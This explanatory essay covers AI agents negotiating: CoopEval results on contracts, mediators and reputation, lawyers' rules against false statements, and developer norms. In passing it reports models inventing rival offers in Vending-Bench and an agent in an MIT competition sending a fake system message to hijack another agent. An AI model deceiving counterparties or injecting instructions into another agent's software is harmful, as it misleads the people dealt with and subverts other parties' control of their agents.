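Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in *CoopEval*. They proved that selfish players can use any of the four to sustain an outcome that is better for every player than the one selfish play leads to. The result holds for repetition when another round is likely enough, and for reputation when there are also full records of past conduct. But the outcome in which everyone defects and rejects any contract is also stable.

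The researchers then tried the arrangements on language models in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
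- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all three.
- In the trust game, an investor who has already put 1 into a business decides whether to add 4. The business quadruples whatever it receives and, without knowing the investor's choice, either shares the proceeds or keeps them.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning before answering. All have stronger successors. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points. The researchers ran each combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

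Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round together and could see what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and an agent saw its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Contracts and mediators applied to a single round. Each agent proposed one, the agents voted for every proposal they approved of, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract or, with mediators, whether to delegate to the winning one.

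In the table, 0% means that the group earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means that it earned as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation with fuller records | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
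| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediators did best on average, but repetition did best in the trust game. A buyer that places a larger order before knowing how the supplier will treat it is in much the same position as the investor in that game. Contracts may therefore offer only a small advantage to two firms that already expect to deal with each other again.

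Mediation worked less well with weaker models. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 85% and 87% with a mediator, while GPT-4o scored 24%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. By the end, contracts, mediators and repetition all produced over 99% of the possible gain. Contracts and mediators clearly outperformed repetition in a mixed population, but repetition did almost as well once selection had removed the weaker players.

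Changing partners reduced cooperation much more, from 59% under repetition to 32% under reputation, and fuller records reduced it further. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Registries that publish agents' ratings may therefore do little for a fair bargainer unless other agents know how to use the ratings.

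Earlier studies found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, but *CoopEval* doesn't show this pattern. Without any arrangement, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it too mostly kept its unit in the public goods game. The two versions of Gemini also had similar results under contracts and mediators. A company therefore can't count on a model to be more cooperative because it skips the reasoning step.

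The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasoning, and self-interest was the most common reason the agents gave for their choices, even when they cooperated. This is encouraging for market designers, because the arrangements worked without relying on the agents to be kind.

### What the arrangements need

In the experiment, a program saw every move and transferred the points automatically. Commercial contracts are harder to enforce because the parties first have to agree on what counts as a breach. A court can establish whether a buyer paid late or invented a rival bid. But it would struggle to tell whether a buyer who refused to go above 80 was greedy or had a better offer elsewhere, because reservation values are private.

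A contract should therefore attach payments to conduct that both sides can check. It could tie price changes at renewal to a published steel index, or require an answer to every offer within three days. It could also make a buyer that asks for a detailed bid and then walks away pay the supplier's costs. In the earlier example of an agent that demanded 95 of 100, the supplier spent 5 on a negotiation from which it expected to gain 4. If the buyer covered the 5 whenever talks failed, the supplier might negotiate again, though the agent could still demand 95.

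Enforcement also has to be cheap. Nobody will sue over a payment of 10, so small contracts need something like a deposit that a marketplace holds and pays out.

Mediators raise a different problem, because whoever runs one may have a stake in the outcome. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to close deals at any price, and suppliers would probably distrust a mediator owned by their largest customer. Publishing the mediator's rule helps only if both sides can confirm that the program follows it.

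A mediator also has to know what each side wants. Suppose it sets the price of the workshop owner's machine halfway between the limits that she and the buyer report. If both honestly report their limits, 60 for her and 100 for him, the price is 80. If she reports 75 instead, the price rises to 87.50. But if she reports 90 and he reports 85, no price fits both reports, and they lose a surplus of 40. Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof covers mediators too, so no pricing rule can remove this problem entirely.

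Both sides also have to consent to the same terms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that players in a prisoner's dilemma won't cooperate if each can only promise payments on its own. People outside the contract have no say in it, even when it harms them. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, full cooperation means both sellers charge the highest price, which would make them a cartel at their customers' expense.

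### Bargaining over the contract

Hard bargaining can return when the parties negotiate the contract itself. The two firms in the running example each average 35 when they both bargain hard without a contract, and 47.5 with one. If one firm refuses to sign unless the other pays it 10 in advance, the other would average 37.5, which is still better than 35, so it has reason to agree. The firm that demanded the payment would average 57.5, more than the 52 it could have got by bargaining hard with a fair counterparty. If both firms insist on such a payment, they sign nothing and average 35 again.

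An example from *CoopEval* has the same problem. One player can either earn the other player 10 and get nothing, or get 1 and leave the other with nothing. If the other player promises to pay 5 for the first option, both are better off. But any payment between 1 and 10 would also leave both better off, so they can still haggle over a surplus of 9.

The contracts the models wrote produced very unequal results. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85, less than Claude would have got if nobody had contributed. The agents contributed in about 88% of cases, too often for free-riding alone to explain such a low figure, so Claude must have paid the others more than it received. Its result varied widely between runs, so a single bad contract may explain much of the loss.

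In the trust game, where full cooperation gives both players 10, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 10.9 with contracts and Qwen averaged 6.1. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. None of the agents were told to bargain hard over the terms, and agents that were might have pushed for a more uneven split. Voting probably limited how greedy the proposals were, since a one-sided proposal needed the approval of the players it would hurt. Two firms drafting a contract have no such vote, although either can refuse to sign.

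Most of the proposals were sound. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. In the trust game, Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. Contracts may also be too complicated for weak agents. Even in a fifth game, where players only had to coordinate on the better of two outcomes, GPT-4o and Qwen had trouble with contracts. They managed with the other arrangements. A small supplier with a cheap agent could sign terms it would have been better off refusing.

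A trade association could spare its members many of these negotiations by writing a standard contract. Large buyers and small suppliers would still argue over its terms, but only once, and the suppliers could negotiate as a group.

### What lawyers may say for a client

Professional rules bind a negotiator in every deal, even when the parties have not accepted a contract or a mediator. Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person while representing a client.

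The rule allows what negotiators call puffery. According to its official comment, people in a negotiation ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or claims about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact. Lawyers also generally have no duty to tell the other side facts that would help it.

Suppose a lawyer sells the machine for the workshop owner, whose limit is 60. He may open at 140, refuse to lower the price, and keep her limit secret. He may probably also claim, falsely, that she won't take less than 80. But he may not invent an offer of 80 from the scrap dealer. The rule permits hard bargaining and even some deception about the client's intentions, but it forbids lies about other offers, such as the cheaper ones that models invented in Vending-Bench.

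An AI agent could follow the same rule, but there is a case for a stricter one. The exception for puffery assumes that both sides know the convention and discount such statements, and a shopper haggling with a retailer's bot may not know the convention.

The main argument against a stricter rule is that it would put an honest agent at a disadvantage against a human lawyer who is allowed to bluff. The agent can reduce this disadvantage by never discussing its limit with anyone. If it discussed the limit only when the truth helped it, the other side could infer from its silence that the truth would not help.

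Lawyers' rules also don't directly address some of the tactics that work on software. A ban on false statements would cover the agent in the MIT competition that sent a fake system message, but not an agent that hid an instruction in a message without stating anything false. A rule for agents would need to forbid attempts to take control of the other side's software, however the message is worded.

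### What developers are considering

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting lawyers about how agents should negotiate. The article relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, so it is weaker evidence than a published policy.

NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, a summary of the article, reports that the company is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is still unclear how an agent should judge whether other agents are reliable without growing ever more suspicious of them. This matters because TASMAN's agents turned down good offers from parties they distrusted.

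Anthropic has also considered giving agents a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic, a French technology site, attributes this to one of the two sources and compares the document to a mandate. The French Civil Code has regulated mandates since 1804, and a person acting under one may not exceed its limits. But an AI agent is not a legal person. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic wrote in April that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people do not exist yet.

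A signed document could solve part of the consent problem. Before accepting a contract from a buyer's agent, a supplier could use the document to check that the agent has authority to sign and up to what amount. The document should keep the price limit private, since a supplier that saw it would ask for that much. The document would prove what the user had told the agent, but not that the agent will obey.

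The same document could also make hard bargaining more effective, because a seller could use it to prove that her agent has orders to accept nothing below 95. Developers would have to decide whether users may publish such orders.

Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report, describes ideas from Anthropic's write-up of Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books on behalf of employees. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

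A duty to seek the best price would fit a single sale better than a long relationship. An agent that gives a supplier slightly better terms to protect next year's contract might breach that duty, unless the client had approved the concession. Agents could also find the test of understanding hard to meet, since those in Project Swap often misjudged which of two books a person preferred.

Project Swap also gives a rough idea of how much users would lose under a rule against ruthlessness. According to Clubic, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on the smaller Haiku. The scores were based on Claude's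 ranking of the books, not the participants' own, and no money was at stake, so the loss could be larger in a negotiation over price.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, rules of conduct will do little about the larger source of inequality, some people having better agents than others. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra only to subscribers to two paid plans. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that capable agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but could widen the gap if wealthier users get them first. Certification could at least set a minimum level of skill for any agent that acts for a client.

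Professional rules also need someone to enforce them. A bar authority can suspend a lawyer who lies, but a developer that writes its own norms has to enforce them against its paying customers. In July, the French competition authority called for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone. Some of the firms it consulted feared that agents negotiating prices with one another would collude. A shared standard would therefore have to protect buyers as well as the companies whose agents follow it.
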